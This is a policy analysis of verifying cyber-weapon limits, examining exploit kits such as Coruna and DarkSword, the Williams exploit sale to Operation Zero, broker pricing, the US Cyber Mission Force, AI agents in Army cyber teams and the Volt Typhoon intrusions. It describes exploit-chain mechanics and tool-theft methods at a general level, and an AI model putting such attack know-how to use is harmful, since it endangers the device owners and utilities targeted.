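Security specialists already use the Common Vulnerability Scoring System to rate vulnerabilities from 0 to 10, mainly by how easily an attacker could use them and what the attacker could then do. Microsoft has its own scale, with "critical" as the highest rating. These ratings help companies decide what to patch first, and they can be assigned before anyone has attacked.

In March 2017 Microsoft issued 18 security bulletins and rated nine of them critical, according to Trend Micro. The bulletin for the flaws behind EternalBlue was one of the nine, so the rating did not single it out. Another, according to Microsoft (2017), concerned a flaw that an attacker could use only if somebody viewed a specially crafted PDF file. Trend Micro's analysts highlighted a different bulletin about file sharing and mentioned the one for EternalBlue only in passing.

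A treaty could still cap the number of exploits for critical flaws, or the sum of the flaws' severity scores, but neither total would reliably track the damage the exploits could do. Two flaws that score 5 are not equivalent to one that scores 10, and a flaw's base score doesn't fall as people install the patch. The score doesn't cover the payload, or the stolen passwords that NotPetya used to get into patched computers. Checking a declared score would also expose the flaw, as any inspection of an exploit does.

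### Reinhold and Reuter's technical assessment

Reinhold and Reuter wanted a way to recognise a cyber weapon before anyone uses it, without guessing at its owner's intentions. They drew up 16 parameters, such as whether the makers tested the program in a dedicated facility, whether an operator can steer it, and whether it has a kill switch. An assessor answers each with "yes", "no", "partially" or "unknown". The answers feed into seven indicators, including how the program spreads and its unintended effects.

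Reinhold and Reuter tried the model on published analyses of three programs. Stuxnet qualified as a cyber weapon, as did Triton, which attackers used against the safety system of a Saudi petrochemical plant. Emotet, a criminal program that infected computers indiscriminately and gave other criminals access to them, did not qualify, although it had caused serious damage. Reinhold and Reuter presume that NotPetya would not qualify either, because its makers did not tailor it to a specific target.

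This description is defensible for a carefully made military tool, and it fits an older view that a weapon's user can reasonably forecast its effects. But a treaty on cyber weapons that relied on it would not cover NotPetya, which the White House called the most destructive and costly cyberattack in history. A state could even avoid the treaty's limit by making its programs less precise.

The model also isn't meant to produce a number. Its designers say that comparing programs would require a scoring system, which they leave to future research. An assessor needs the program's code or technical documents, which an exporter might provide when applying for a licence but a rival's intelligence agency would not. Even with the released code, analysts cannot answer every question. One parameter is whether the owner stores the payload securely, which mattered most in the case of EternalBlue. The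 answer for both Stuxnet and Triton was "unknown".

### Damage measured afterwards

Losses can at least be observed, and they reflect the effects of patching, network links and luck, which the other methods miss. Governments can use them to decide on sanctions or compensation. But losses are known only after an attack, which is too late for measuring a weapon. By this measure, EternalBlue would have counted for almost nothing during the five years the NSA used it, then for billions of dollars in 2017, though it exploited the same flaw throughout. It would also be unclear whether to add those billions to the total for the country that wrote the exploit or the totals for the countries that used it.

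Victims may not know their own losses. NHS England identified 6,912 cancelled appointments and estimated that the total was above 19,000, but it did not plan to establish the exact number. The health department did not know how much the disruption had cost. A second release of the same program would do a different amount of damage, because many of the first victims would have installed the patch.

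Evidence collected after an attack is more useful for enforcing a rule about conduct, such as a ban on releasing destructive self-spreading programs, than for enforcing a limit on stockpiles. Stuxnet's makers limited its damage, which shows that a state can choose not to release something like NotPetya. WannaCry and NotPetya both left copies of their code on victims' computers for investigators to study. The stolen exploit did not identify the attackers, but Bossert said that other parts of WannaCry, and how they were put together, helped to connect it to North Korea. Britain took about five months to publicly blame North Korea for WannaCry and nearly eight to blame Russia for NotPetya. A government can still impose penalties after such a delay, but inspectors enforcing a stockpile limit have to find the weapon before anyone uses it.

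## Coruna and Operation Zero: cyber capability bought on the market

A government that cannot write or steal an exploit may still be able to buy one. Private companies find vulnerabilities, build working tools that exploit them and sell those tools, mainly to governments. Brokers resell what others have found. Two recent cases show how such tools pass from one owner to the next. Within a year, three very different groups used Coruna, a kit for breaking into iPhones. Operation Zero, a Russian broker, bought eight tools stolen from an American defence contractor.

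### Three users of one kit

Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Coruna* (2026) describes 23 exploits in five exploit chains. They worked on iPhones running iOS 13.0 (released in September 2019) through 17.2.1 (December 2023).

The victim only had to open a web page. Hidden code on the page identified the phone's model and iOS version, and stopped if the owner was browsing privately or had turned on Lockdown Mode, Apple's high-security setting. Otherwise it loaded a matching exploit to take control of part of the browser. Further exploits got the attacker out of the browser's sandbox and into the core of the operating system, where a payload could read the owner's data. The kit had five browser exploits, and each one after the first covers iOS versions starting with the one in which Apple fixed the flaw used by the previous exploit. The developers evidently kept replacing exploits that Apple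 had blocked, as Smeets would expect of a well-funded owner.

In February 2025 Google captured part of an exploit chain used by a surveillance company's customer. That summer it found the same code being delivered through many hacked Ukrainian websites, from shops to suppliers of industrial equipment. The code attacked only selected iPhone users in one area, and Google attributes the campaign to a suspected Russian espionage group. By the end of the year the whole kit was on a large number of fake Chinese finance sites, where it attacked visitors from any location. Its payload there stole from cryptocurrency wallets and searched the owner's notes for phrases such as "bank account". Google attributes these sites to a criminal group operating from China. The group had left a debugging version on one site with the developers' internal names still in it, and from these Google learned that the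 kit was probably called Coruna.

None of the three needed a zero-day by then. Ars Technica's *Feds take notice of iOS vulnerabilities exploited under mysterious circumstances* (2026) reports that Apple had patched all the flaws before Google saw Coruna exploit them, although attackers had used some of them as zero-days in earlier campaigns. Old phones remained vulnerable, and in March 2026 the US government's cybersecurity agency was still ordering federal departments to patch three of the flaws.

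### Who built Coruna

Google established who used the kit, but not who made it or how it spread. Google Threat Intelligence Group calls the route "unclear" but says it suggests an active second-hand market. The comments in the code are in native English. Two of the exploits use flaws also exploited in Operation Triangulation, an iPhone spying campaign the Russian security company Kaspersky discovered in 2023. According to CyberMaterial, Kaspersky has since concluded that the same authors wrote the core exploits for both.

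iVerify, a phone-security company that had been tracking Coruna independently, states in its *Coruna Executive Summary* (2026) that the United States built the kit and that it later leaked or was stolen. The company's cofounder Rocky Cole told WIRED that the kit had cost millions of dollars and resembled other code publicly attributed to the US government, as quoted in Schneier on Security's *Possible US Government iPhone Hacking Tool Leaked* (2026). This is an expert's reading of the code, and it could be wrong because programmers can copy one another's style.

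Two former employees of the US contractor L3Harris told TechCrunch that the company's hacking-tools division, Trenchant, had developed at least part of the kit. TechNadu's *US Contractor Trenchant Reportedly Linked to Global iPhone Hacking Toolkit Coruna* adds that, by their account, Coruna was definitely the internal name of a component. The matching name would be striking, but Google had presumably published it before they confirmed it. If the former employees are right, a tool made for Western intelligence agencies ended up with Russian spies and then with thieves. The kit's three users are well documented, whoever developed it.

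### DarkSword

Fifteen days after the Coruna findings, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Proliferation of DarkSword* (2026) described a second iPhone exploit kit used by several groups. DarkSword is a single chain that exploits six vulnerabilities in iOS 18.4 to 18.7, some of them zero-days. From November 2025, Google saw it on a fake Snapchat site aimed at people in Saudi Arabia, in campaigns in Turkey and Malaysia linked to the Turkish surveillance vendor PARS Defense, and on hacked Ukrainian websites. The suspected Russian group that had used Coruna was behind the Ukrainian attacks. Google thinks others probably have DarkSword too.

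The users' copies differed. The Saudi campaign's version sometimes sent a phone the wrong exploit, while the PARS Defense version chose correctly. The suspected Russian group's copy did not support iOS 18.7, even though other users already had that support. Google also found three different payloads.

### Eight tools and a Russian broker

The Williams case shows how a tool can get from a contractor to the market. On 24 February 2026, a US judge sentenced Peter Williams, an Australian, to 87 months in prison. According to the Department of Justice's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Sentenced to 87 Months*, he had stolen eight "cyber-exploit components" from his employer over three years and sold them to a Russian broker for cryptocurrency. The employer was supposed to sell them only to the US government and selected allies.

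The journalist Kim Zetter reports in Zero Day's *Trenchant Exec Who Sold His Employer's Zero-Day Exploits to Russian Buyer Sentenced* that Williams's employer, Trenchant, kept its code on a network with no internet connection. Williams copied the tools onto a portable drive, removed anything that identified him or the company, and sold them under the name John Taylor. He made his first sale in April 2022. Trenchant did not learn until October 2024 that a foreign broker had some of its code, and it then put Williams in charge of the internal inquiry. He kept selling until June 2025. CyberScoop notes that prosecutors do not accuse Trenchant or L3Harris of wrongdoing.

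The two cases may be connected, since both lead to Trenchant. But the court records don't identify the eight tools, so they can't confirm that Coruna leaked through Williams.

The size of the loss is also uncertain. The Justice Department says Williams admitted costing his employer $35 million. Zero Day traces that figure to an FBI interview in which he estimated the worth of only two of the tools. In May 2026 the court ordered him to pay the companies $10 million, on top of $1.3 million he already owed in restitution. His own contracts had promised him a little over $4 million for all eight tools. The value of the same tools evidently varies widely depending on who sells them and who does the estimating, which makes money an unreliable unit for a treaty that can't count exploits.

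On the day of the sentence, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on the broker, Operation Zero, its owner Sergey Zelenyuk, and five associated people and companies. One of the associates is a suspected member of Trickbot, a criminal gang behind ransomware attacks on American hospitals. The State Department added its own sanctions, which Baker McKenzie describes as the first use of a law against stealing American trade secrets. The department's fact sheet, carried in Scoop's *Designation Of Russia-Based Zero-Day Exploits Broker And Affiliates For Theft*, says that Zelenyuk set up a company in the United Arab Emirates, probably in part to avoid earlier sanctions on Russian bank accounts. American officials say that Operation Zero passed some of the stolen tools to at least one other unauthorised user, whom they have not named.

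### How the trade works

*Crash (exploit) and burn* (DeSombre Bernsen, 2025), an Atlantic Council study, draws on interviews with about thirty people, including founders of companies that sell exploits and officials who buy them. Finding a flaw in a widely used product and writing a reliable exploit for it now takes six to 18 months of full-time work. The RAND study's median of 22 days for BUSBY covered only writing the exploit, and much of BUSBY's collection predates defences that phone and browser makers have since added. The interviewees think only a few hundred people in the world can consistently produce such exploits.

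Researchers who find flaws but don't know anyone in government usually sell to a broker, who may sell to another broker. A former White House cyber official said a researcher might accept $100,000 for a flaw that costs the final customer $750,000 to $1 million. The customer may not know who found the flaw, and the researcher may not know how many governments have bought it.

Brokers also sell individual parts of an exploit chain. A single exploit rarely achieves much against a modern phone's many layers of protection, so a company with a browser exploit may buy the rest of the chain from others. The finished chain then uses flaws that earlier sellers also know about.

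The Williams contracts are the best public evidence of the terms sellers and buyers agree on. The broker checked that the code worked before paying a lump sum, with more to follow if the code kept working.

| Contract | Price | Terms |
| --- | --- | --- |
| April 2022 | About $240,000 | More money once the broker had confirmed that the exploit worked, and for later updates |
| December 2023 | $2 million | In line with a reward the broker had advertised that September |
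| June 2025 | $500,000 | $300,000 first, then two payments of $100,000 |
| One of the contracts | $10,000 a month | At least three months of support after the sale |

A seller who provides support may be able to adapt the code after a patch, so the customer is partly buying the seller's future work. An inspector who found the code on the customer's computer would not see that part of the purchase.

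Some brokers publish the prices they will pay, as Operation Zero did before its $2 million purchase. MeriTalk reports that the Treasury accused the network of offering rewards for exploits of American-built software. These price lists are among the few public parts of the trade, and are a useful guide to which targets are in demand and hard to break into. But they don't show whether anyone has accepted an offer, or which exploits the broker already has.

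Customers often want exclusivity, and some American agencies do not let their suppliers sell the same exploit even to another American agency. Some customers pay a flat fee for a year's access to everything a company finds. A few have bought a company's entire catalogue to hide which exploit they wanted, though rising prices are probably making this less common. Customers with less expertise can buy a complete spyware service, in which the supplier provides the exploits and keeps them working.

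### American and Chinese supply chains

The American government buys much of its cyber capability from large defence contractors such as RTX and L3Harris. These contractors rely on small specialist firms and foreign researchers, who can rarely get the security clearances needed to bid directly. DeSombre Bernsen argues that this arrangement and the agencies' insistence on tools that nobody will detect make buying slow and expensive. American technology companies also make it harder. Google has a team that looks for zero-days, and WhatsApp successfully sued the Israeli spyware maker NSO Group for breaking into its users' phones.

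In China, technology companies are part of the supply. Since 2021, any company that makes software there has had to report newly discovered flaws to the government within 48 hours, and officials encourage it to include code showing how the flaw works. That year, an engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported a serious flaw in Log4j, a widely used piece of software, to its American maintainers instead of to Chinese regulators. The regulators then suspended a partnership with Alibaba for six months. Flaws that contestants demonstrate at the Tianfu Cup, a hacking competition, go to the police ministry. Provincial and city police bureaus also buy directly from contractors. One contractor, iSoon, listed more than fifty clients and sold stolen data and hacking services as well as tools.

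The two systems also differ in what they do with an exploit that others are about to discover. American agencies tend to stop using it. By DeSombre Bernsen's account, China's most skilled teams use a new exploit first, and the government then shares it with other teams. In 2021 a Chinese group was exploiting a flaw in Microsoft's Exchange email servers two days before a Taiwanese researcher reported it to Microsoft. Several more Chinese groups had the exploit before Microsoft released the patch on 2 March, and attacks became widespread the next day. The later groups benefited from an exploit that an American agency might already have abandoned, so equal stocks of exploits would not give the two countries equal capability.

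DeSombre Bernsen concludes that China's supply is much larger. That may well be true, but the evidence is mostly about hackers, contests and companies, because nobody outside the two governments can count the exploits. Her account of China relies heavily on foreign analysts. Many of her American interviewees work in the industry and would benefit from the larger budgets she recommends, and she acknowledges that many are current or former colleagues. They are probably more reliable on how sellers and buyers deal with each other, where they have first-hand experience.

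### What a market does to a count

Suppose a state truthfully declares that it has no exploits, and inspectors somehow confirm this. The next day, the state could buy an iPhone exploit chain from a broker, receive the file over the internet, and be able to break into phones. If it already paid for a year's access to a supplier's catalogue, it might not even need a new contract. Under New START, neither side could have bought a missile overnight from a dealer.

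Counting contracts instead of files would be hard for a treaty, because governments keep the contracts secret too, and Williams signed his under a false name. But the market doesn't always have what a buyer needs. DeSombre Bernsen warns that a government which loses a bought exploit has no guarantee of finding a similar one. Brokers are much more likely to have an exploit for a popular phone than for the pump controllers of one waterworks, and buying an exploit doesn't provide access to the target's network. An empty inventory is therefore least informative about a state's ability to attack widely used products.

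Several states may also count the same exploit. If five states declare 20 exploits each, they could have anything from 20 to 100 different ones. If all five have the same 20, the software makers' patches will disarm them all at once. To find out how many they share, the states would have to compare their collections, which would reveal the flaws. Cryptographic fingerprints, which might help to verify that an exploit no longer works, would not help here because they match only if two files are identical. The copies of DarkSword had already diverged, so two owners of the same chain would appear to have different weapons.

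Even the owner of an exploit can't tell how many others have it. DeSombre Bernsen concludes that governments can "almost never be sure they truly have a 'unique capability.'" If a buyer discovers that someone else has its exclusive exploit, the seller can say that another researcher found the same flaw independently, which happens often enough to be believable.

Someone who sells an exploit can keep a copy, and there is no way to prove that none exists. Payment by instalments gives the seller some reason to be honest, because a second customer makes discovery more likely and the later instalments depend on the exploit still working. But this only goes so far. A second sale is profitable when

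P > q × D

Here *P* is the price the second buyer offers, *D* is the money the first buyer still owes, and *q* is the added risk that the exploit stops working before the first buyer pays that money. In the June 2025 contract, *D* was $200,000. If a second sale raised the risk by 30 percentage points, the seller would lose $60,000 on average, so any offer above $60,000 would be worth taking unless the seller feared losing the first buyer's future business.

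The buyer can also resell. According to Zero Day, Williams found out during his three years of selling that a South Korean broker was using code he had written and sold to the Russians. An honest seller may also be wrong about who has its tools. In 2023, Trenchant could have sincerely assured its customers that only they and the company had them, when Williams, its future general manager, had been selling them for a year.

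Trading exploits leaves traces, such as payments, companies, advertisements and customers, that storing them on a disk does not. American officials used such traces to identify Operation Zero's owner and his company in the United Arab Emirates. But the sanctions came nearly four years after the first sale, and the officials did not fully account for where the tools had gone.

### The Pall Mall Process

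France and Britain launched the Pall Mall Process in 2024 to govern this market. It brings together governments, companies, researchers and campaigners, and Lawfare describes its aim as shaping suppliers' behaviour. According to the French Foreign Ministry's *Pall Mall Process* (2025), 45 states and international organisations attended a conference in Paris in April 2025 and produced a code of practice for states. Just Security's *One Step Forward?* counted 21 countries that signed the code at the conference. Lawfare later counted 25, and the UK government (2025) recorded Belgium as a signatory in October.

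The code addresses states as regulators of the companies that sell hacking tools, as customers of those companies and as users of the tools. States can probably exert the most influence as customers, because governments are the main buyers and can refuse to deal with a supplier that also sells to abusive regimes. The United States adopted such a rule in a 2023 executive order, which barred its agencies from using commercial spyware that posed security risks or a significant risk of misuse by foreign governments. It also led a separate voluntary agreement on spyware that year, which had 23 signatories by early 2025, according to CyberScoop. Outsiders can check whether a government has adopted such rules without seeing any exploits, but they cannot check whether its intelligence agencies follow them.

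The UK government's *The Pall Mall Process Code of Practice for States* (2025) is "voluntary and non-binding" and sets no limit on how many tools a state may buy. It covers only commercial tools, so it does not apply to exploits that an agency writes itself. DeSombre Bernsen found that China had not engaged with the process by 2025. She also thinks the follow-up work has concentrated on international law and guides to national policy, and neglected early proposals on the exploit trade itself, such as clear guidelines for sellers.

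The other gap is the sellers' cooperation. *Spyware reform led by France and UK advances* (Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, 2025) quotes participants who worried that the companies might not support the process. A supplier that wants contracts from the signatories has a reason to accept their conditions, but Operation Zero, which openly advertises to the Russian government, has little to gain from doing so.

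## The US Cyber Mission Force: capability as people and organisation

A government that has bought an exploit still needs people to choose a target, get into its network and run the operation. In the United States, many of these people belong to the Cyber Mission Force, the operational arm of US Cyber Command. American officials publish enough about the force for outsiders to compile something close to an order of battle, a list of military units with their sizes and roles. The force is therefore a good test of whether a treaty could count people and teams instead of exploits.

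### Teams and people

The Defense Department began building the force in 2012, and all 133 of the planned teams were fully operational by May 2018. The Army, Navy, Air Force and Marine Corps recruit and train the members, then supply them to Cyber Command. DefenseScoop's *12 of 14 new cyber mission force teams now established* lists the original teams by role:

| Type of team | Number | Work |
| --- | --- | --- |
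| Cyber protection | 68 | Hunt for intruders on the military's own networks |
| Combat mission | 27 | Run operations, mostly offensive, for other military commands |
| National mission | 13 | Defend the country against foreign hackers |
| Support | 25 | Provide intelligence and planning for the combat and national mission teams |

In 2021 the Secretary of Defense ordered 14 more teams by September 2028, for a total of 147. A spokesperson confirmed that 12 of the new teams existed but would not give their types, citing operational security. But DefenseScoop reported plans for six Air Force teams (two protection, two combat, two support) and, from an unnamed source, four Navy teams (two combat, two support). The Army's four teams were the only ones whose types readers still did not know.

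The force had just over 6,200 members in May 2018, about 47 per team. Wider definitions give much larger totals, as auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress, found in GAO's *DOD Cyberspace Operations* (2025):

| Organisations counted, around the end of 2024 | Military and civilian staff | Contractors |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 81 organisations aligned with Cyber Command | 14,542 | 6,285 |
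| All 434 Pentagon organisations that conduct cyber operations | 60,763 | 9,501 |

The larger count is incomplete, even though it includes many people who only keep the military's networks running. The Pentagon had no ready way to identify its own cyber staff, so the auditors sent questionnaires to 134 organisations and then found 360 more. They left out more than 3,000 Navy positions aboard ships because nobody could identify such staff consistently across the department. Authorised posts were also a poor guide to staff numbers. One organisation had 92 people in 34 posts, while another had filled only nine of its 27. The audit, which also looked for duplicated work, took almost two years with the department's full cooperation.

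Teams are not a consistent unit either. According to U.S. Cyber Command, the Cyber National Mission Force, the part of the Cyber Mission Force that defends the country, has about 2,000 people in 39 teams. The original 133 teams included 13 national mission teams, so the other 26 are presumably protection and support teams assigned to it.

### What the figures tell a rival

A foreign planner can learn a fair amount from this. About half the original teams are defensive, and the first substantial expansion in almost a decade increased the number of teams by only about a tenth. The planner can also see who would probably take part in a given war, because the Navy's cyber headquarters supports the Indo-Pacific Command and the Air Force's supports the European Command.

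But the figures don't show which foreign networks the teams have entered or which exploits they hold. They also leave out the NSA, although the same general runs both the NSA and Cyber Command. The NSA used the EternalBlue exploit for years, and the table of teams would not have revealed it.

The figures also do not show how effective the teams are, and even people with access to classified information disagree about that. In the Hear This Idea interview *Max Smeets on Barriers to Cyberweapons*, Smeets, who wrote *A Matter of Time*, gives the American cyber campaign against Islamic State as an example. Ash Carter, the former defence secretary, thought the military had offered few useful options, whereas some generals considered the campaign highly effective. Smeets suspects that such judgements depend partly on a person's job.

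### Ready in May, short of staff in November

To qualify as fully operational, a team needed an approved plan for its work and a high percentage of trained and certified members, and it had to perform its mission in a simulation, according to U.S. Cyber Command's *Cyber Mission Force achieves Full Operational Capability* (2018). All 133 teams had qualified by May 2018. GAO's *DOD Training* (2019) reported that by November 2018 many of them no longer had enough trained people to meet the command's readiness standards, although the number of teams had not changed.

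The losses came partly from reassignment. An operator might spend three years in a critical cyber job before the Army or Navy moved her to an unrelated one, where her skills faded. Many left instead for private companies, which paid two or three times as much, according to Breaking Defense's *Pentagon releases 'revised' plan to boost cyber talent, 'domain mastery'* (2025). The services also had little reason to give Cyber Command their best people when their own ships and squadrons were short of staff.

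General Joshua Rudd, who commands both Cyber Command and the NSA, told senators that his forces now meet the readiness standards but are "insufficiently scaled for the threat environment" (Rudd 2026, *Posture Statement of General Joshua M. Rudd*). This is weaker evidence than an audit, because a commander has reasons to tell Congress both that his troops are ready and that he needs more of them.

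The latest reorganisation, Cybercom 2.0, is meant to keep skilled people longer. The Pentagon announced it in November 2025, and in August 2026 Pete Hegseth called it the command's largest transformation in more than 16 years, according to ANI's *Pete Hegseth Unveils Cybercom 2.0* (2026). It creates three new bodies, one each for talent management, advanced training and tool development. In its public summary, the Pentagon promises operators longer tours, specialised careers and extra pay for mastery.

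Internal documents showed some troops facing cuts of $100 to $1,000 a month under the new pay scheme (Lawrence, 2026, *The Pentagon's new cyber mastery incentive model promised a 'new era.'*). Two weeks later, the Pentagon let the services keep their old schemes for a year (Lawrence, 2026, *Pentagon averts cyber pay cuts — for now — with one-year C-MIP 'transition plan'*). Officials would not say how many people the change affected, and some cited operational security. Other parts of the reorganisation will take until fiscal 2032 or 2033, according to The Record. A more radical proposal, to create a separate Cyber Force under the Army, narrowly failed in the Senate in June (Novelly, 2026, *Push for new Cyber Force service branch narrowly fails in the Senate*).

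Rudd says the new model will let the command "overmatch quantity with quality". If it works, the force could become much more capable while the published number of teams stays the same.

### Smeets's five ingredients

More than 40 states have publicly set up a military cyber command, according to Smeets (2022), in *Building a Cyber Force Is Even Harder Than You Thought*, and at least a dozen more plan to. Yet relatively few of them conduct disruptive operations. Smeets explains the gap with a framework called PETIO, after the five things an effective force needs:

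- **People.** Stuxnet required centrifuge specialists as well as programmers.
- **Exploits.** EternalBlue let the NSA into unpatched Windows computers.
- **Tools.** A program like Beacon lets an operator search a network and copy files once inside.
- **Infrastructure.** Operators need servers to control their programs and private networks to practise on.
- **Organisation.** Somebody has to approve operations, plan careers and settle what the law allows. A German or Dutch cyber command, for example, needs a parliamentary mandate to attack.

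Smeets considers people the most important part of a cyber capability. Organisation affects them directly, because a command that isn't allowed to operate in peacetime, even to spy, has trouble recruiting, training and keeping good hackers. Its members practise on a cyber range that only approximates a real network. Some units in NATO countries have never carried out a disruptive operation, while Russian units have years of experience in Ukraine.

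He also distinguishes easy operations from hard ones. A thief can smash the window of any parked car on a dark street and take a handbag, but taking one particular handbag from a moving car at two o'clock requires surveillance, timing and probably several accomplices. Similarly, a cyber force that doesn't care whom it hits needs much less skill than one that must disable a chosen system at a chosen hour without harming anyone else.

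Rebecca Slayton, a scholar of technology and security at Cornell University, argues in *What Is the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance?* (2017) that no technology gives attackers a general advantage. In her account, the outcome depends on the skills and organisation of the two sides in a particular contest, and attackers have often succeeded because defenders managed their systems poorly. WannaCry fits her argument, since a patch was available for most of the hospital computers it infected. Counting one side's teams therefore can't predict the outcome, which depends partly on whether the other side installs updates.

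### Two office buildings

Cyber units work in ordinary-looking buildings. In 2013 the American security company Mandiant identified Unit 61398 of the Chinese army as the probable source of a long campaign of theft from foreign companies. Mandiant traced the intrusions to internet addresses in Shanghai, many of them in the district where the unit occupied a twelve-storey office building. From the building's size, it estimated that the unit employed hundreds of people, or perhaps thousands. American prosecutors charged five of the unit's officers the following year.

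Unit 74455 of Russia's GRU is better known as Sandworm. An American indictment in 2018 gave its address as 22 Kirova Street in Khimki, just outside Moscow, a building that GRU staff called the Tower. The six officers whom prosecutors charged in 2020 over NotPetya belonged to this unit.

A satellite could photograph both buildings, but investigators needed other evidence to learn what people did inside. Even the physical clues for Unit 61398 came from following its communications. *Verification in Cyberspace* (Reinhold and Reuter, 2024) mentions that Mandiant's analysts used the growth in network capacity around the unit to support their conclusion (the chapter places the unit in Beijing, but it was in Shanghai).

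A missile field is far easier to recognise than a cyber unit because it has fenced silos, heavy lids and special transport vehicles. An enrichment plant is harder to recognise than a missile field because its machinery can be underground, but it still needs thousands of centrifuges and a supply of uranium. Inspectors at Natanz could count the broken centrifuges as they were taken out of the building. If Unit 74455 moved to another office, its staff could take their laptops with them, and an inspector would find empty desks at the old office in Khimki.

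### A treaty that limits teams or staff

Suppose the United States and a rival each agree to keep no more than 40 offensive teams. The 27 combat and 13 national mission teams in the original American force would exactly reach that limit. But the United States would also have 68 protection teams, whose members study how intruders get in. It could retrain some of them for attack without building anything or moving a vehicle. Negotiators could instead count every cyber team, whatever its role, an arbitrary rule like the one they adopted for New START's bombers. But that would also limit the number of people who defend military networks, which few governments would accept while criminals and other states keep attacking those networks.

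Limiting staff instead of teams would prevent a state from evading the limit by making its teams bigger. But if the limit covered only soldiers and officials, the state could hire more contractors, who already make up about 30 percent of the people in organisations aligned with Cyber Command. Including contractors would require access to companies' payrolls and a rule for counting people who do this work part-time, such as an engineer who spends one day a week on exploits.

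Other skilled people have no formal ties to a government. Benincasa (2026), in *Cyber (Dis)armament in Practice*, describes how hacking contests turn amateurs into professional researchers, and argues that this talent is hard to regulate or even locate because it depends on skill rather than physical facilities. The contestants whose discoveries reach China's police ministry through the Tianfu Cup would not be listed as military personnel.

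Small groups can also do a lot of harm. The NotPetya indictment named only six officers, although others may have helped. The Belarusian Cyber Partisans, a small opposition group, disrupted railways that carried Russian military supplies.

The best argument for a headcount limit is that experts are scarce. A force with half as many can probably run fewer difficult operations like Stuxnet at once. But Smeets's distinction between easy and hard operations implies that the limit would mostly restrict precise attacks, which need large teams of specialists. A state willing to release an indiscriminate attack like NotPetya could stay well below the limit.

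### What outsiders could still monitor

Reinhold and Reuter accept that nobody can count malware, and propose monitoring the facilities and networks that cyber units use. Verification traditionally relies on restricting locations, counting objects, measuring quantities against a threshold or tracking trade. Of these methods, Reinhold and Reuter think thresholds suit cyberspace best, because compliance often depends on how much of something a state uses rather than whether it has it.

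They first suggest measuring a facility from outside:

- its electricity supply and consumption
- its cooling capacity and the heat it produces
- the capacity of its network lines and the traffic on them
- the number and capacity of its links to other networks
- the number of staff who maintain its computers

Many data centres already record most of these, and a sudden increase, such as the extra power used by a building full of new servers, could reveal that a state is expanding a cyber unit. But the measurements cover computing of any kind, including a tax office's. Reinhold and Reuter call some of them "mere generic values" and note that a fixed power limit of 10 kilowatts, for example, would allow more computing every few years as hardware improves. A hacking team may also need little computing, and six officers with laptops would barely change a building's power consumption.

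The second set of measurements is more revealing. Monitors would record metadata for traffic in and out of a declared network, showing who contacted whom, when, and how much data they sent. They could also watch for connections to Tor, which hides the origin of internet traffic, and compare the traffic with public databases of vulnerabilities to detect known exploits. To protect secrets, the recorder could store only the network a message came from, not the computer. Each log entry could carry a cryptographic fingerprint based on the entries before it, so that nobody could alter an old entry unnoticed.

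In the invented waterworks example, such a log might show that an army network contacted the company's gateway at three in the morning. If the monitors had also recorded the content, they might recognise the overlong username once the flaw became public. Reinhold and Reuter offer this kind of later analysis as a partial answer to zero-days, which no database contains when a state first uses them. But zero-days can stay undisclosed for a long time, so recognising one could take years, and the monitors might never recognise an encoded exploit.

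Coe and Vaynman's dilemma applies here too, because records detailed enough to reveal cheating could also show a rival the state's legitimate intelligence operations and how its networks connect.

The more basic objection is that monitors can only watch networks they know about. A fingerprinted log proves that nobody changed the recorded traffic, but not that all the traffic passed through the recorder. A unit could work from a rented flat with an ordinary internet connection. Reinhold and Reuter leave circumvention to future research. Their methods look much more useful for a state that wants to demonstrate restraint at a declared site than for finding a hidden unit.

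### AI agents on the team

These limits on staff hold only if more work requires more people. The US Army is already testing whether it does, according to *ARCYBER expanding use of AI agents for network operations* (2026). In April 2026 Army Cyber Command set up Task Force Lexington, with nearly a dozen soldiers and civilians, to develop AI agents for cyber work. They began with a few roles, such as exploitation analyst and data engineer. By October they had "mapped out" an entire Cyber Protection Team of agents.

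The task force trains the agents and tests them in a sandbox before letting them work on the Army's part of the military network. Human operators check the agents' work and retrain the agents before the next task. Lieutenant General Christopher Eubank, who heads the command, said that none had strayed yet and that his staff would loosen the restrictions gradually. The Army has not published a comparison of the agents with a human team, and protection teams defend networks rather than attack them. But Rudd told the Senate in April that Cyber Command was also using AI for exploitation, and that some of its pilot projects were already affecting operations.

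While people check the work, the amount that agents can do depends on

agents at work = supervisors × agents per supervisor

If 12 people can each supervise four AI agents, their unit has 48 agents, about the average number of people in a Cyber Mission Force team in 2018. If better agents and looser restrictions let each person supervise 40, it would have 480. These ratios are invented, and an agent may do more or less than a human operator. But under a treaty that counted staff, the unit would count as 12 people in both cases.

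AI agents could take over much of the technical work and help to find exploits, but Smeets's framework suggests that people would still have to choose targets, approve attacks and answer for mistakes. An attacker who doesn't care about mistakes needs fewer of these people, so agents may help reckless groups more than careful ones.

Counting AI agents would be a worse measure of cyber capability than counting staff. Training an operator takes months or years, but a state with enough computers can start another hundred copies of an agent in minutes and delete them before an inspector arrives.

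## Volt Typhoon: access planted in advance

Human operators and AI agents both need a way into a foreign network before they can do anything to it. Some states seek that access years before they might need it, a practice officials call prepositioning. The best-documented case is that of Volt Typhoon, a hacking group that the United States and its allies link to the Chinese government.

Microsoft and Western intelligence agencies publicly described Volt Typhoon in May 2023. In February 2024 CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, published a fuller account, *PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, with the NSA, the FBI and agencies in Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand. The group had broken into the office networks of organisations on the US mainland and in territories such as Guam, a Pacific island with large American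 bases. Most of the victims were in communications, energy, transport and water. In some networks the group had kept its access for at least five years.

The American agencies concluded with high confidence that the group wanted to be able to move from office computers to the systems that control physical equipment, and to disrupt those systems in a crisis or war. China denies any involvement. Its officials have usually blamed a criminal outfit, according to the Benton Institute's *In Secret Meeting, China Acknowledged Role in U.S. Infrastructure Hacks*.

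### Ten months in a small town's utility

On a Friday in November 2023, the FBI called Nick Lawler, general manager of the public utility that supplies water and electricity to Littleton, Massachusetts, a town of about 10,000 people. Lawler told the American Public Power Association, a trade body, that the caller described the utility as one of about 200 victims of Volt Typhoon and asked him to click on a link in his personal email. He suspected a scam and called the bureau's local office to check, but he was still not convinced when federal agents arrived at his office on Monday morning.

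The intruders got in through a firewall that an outside contractor had failed to patch. They stole login details and posed as an employee rather than installing malware, as CBS News reported in *China's capacity to hack the U.S. is growing, former NSA head says*. The utility did not regularly change the passwords for key systems, and its network had no internal barriers, so an administrator's password gave access to all of it.

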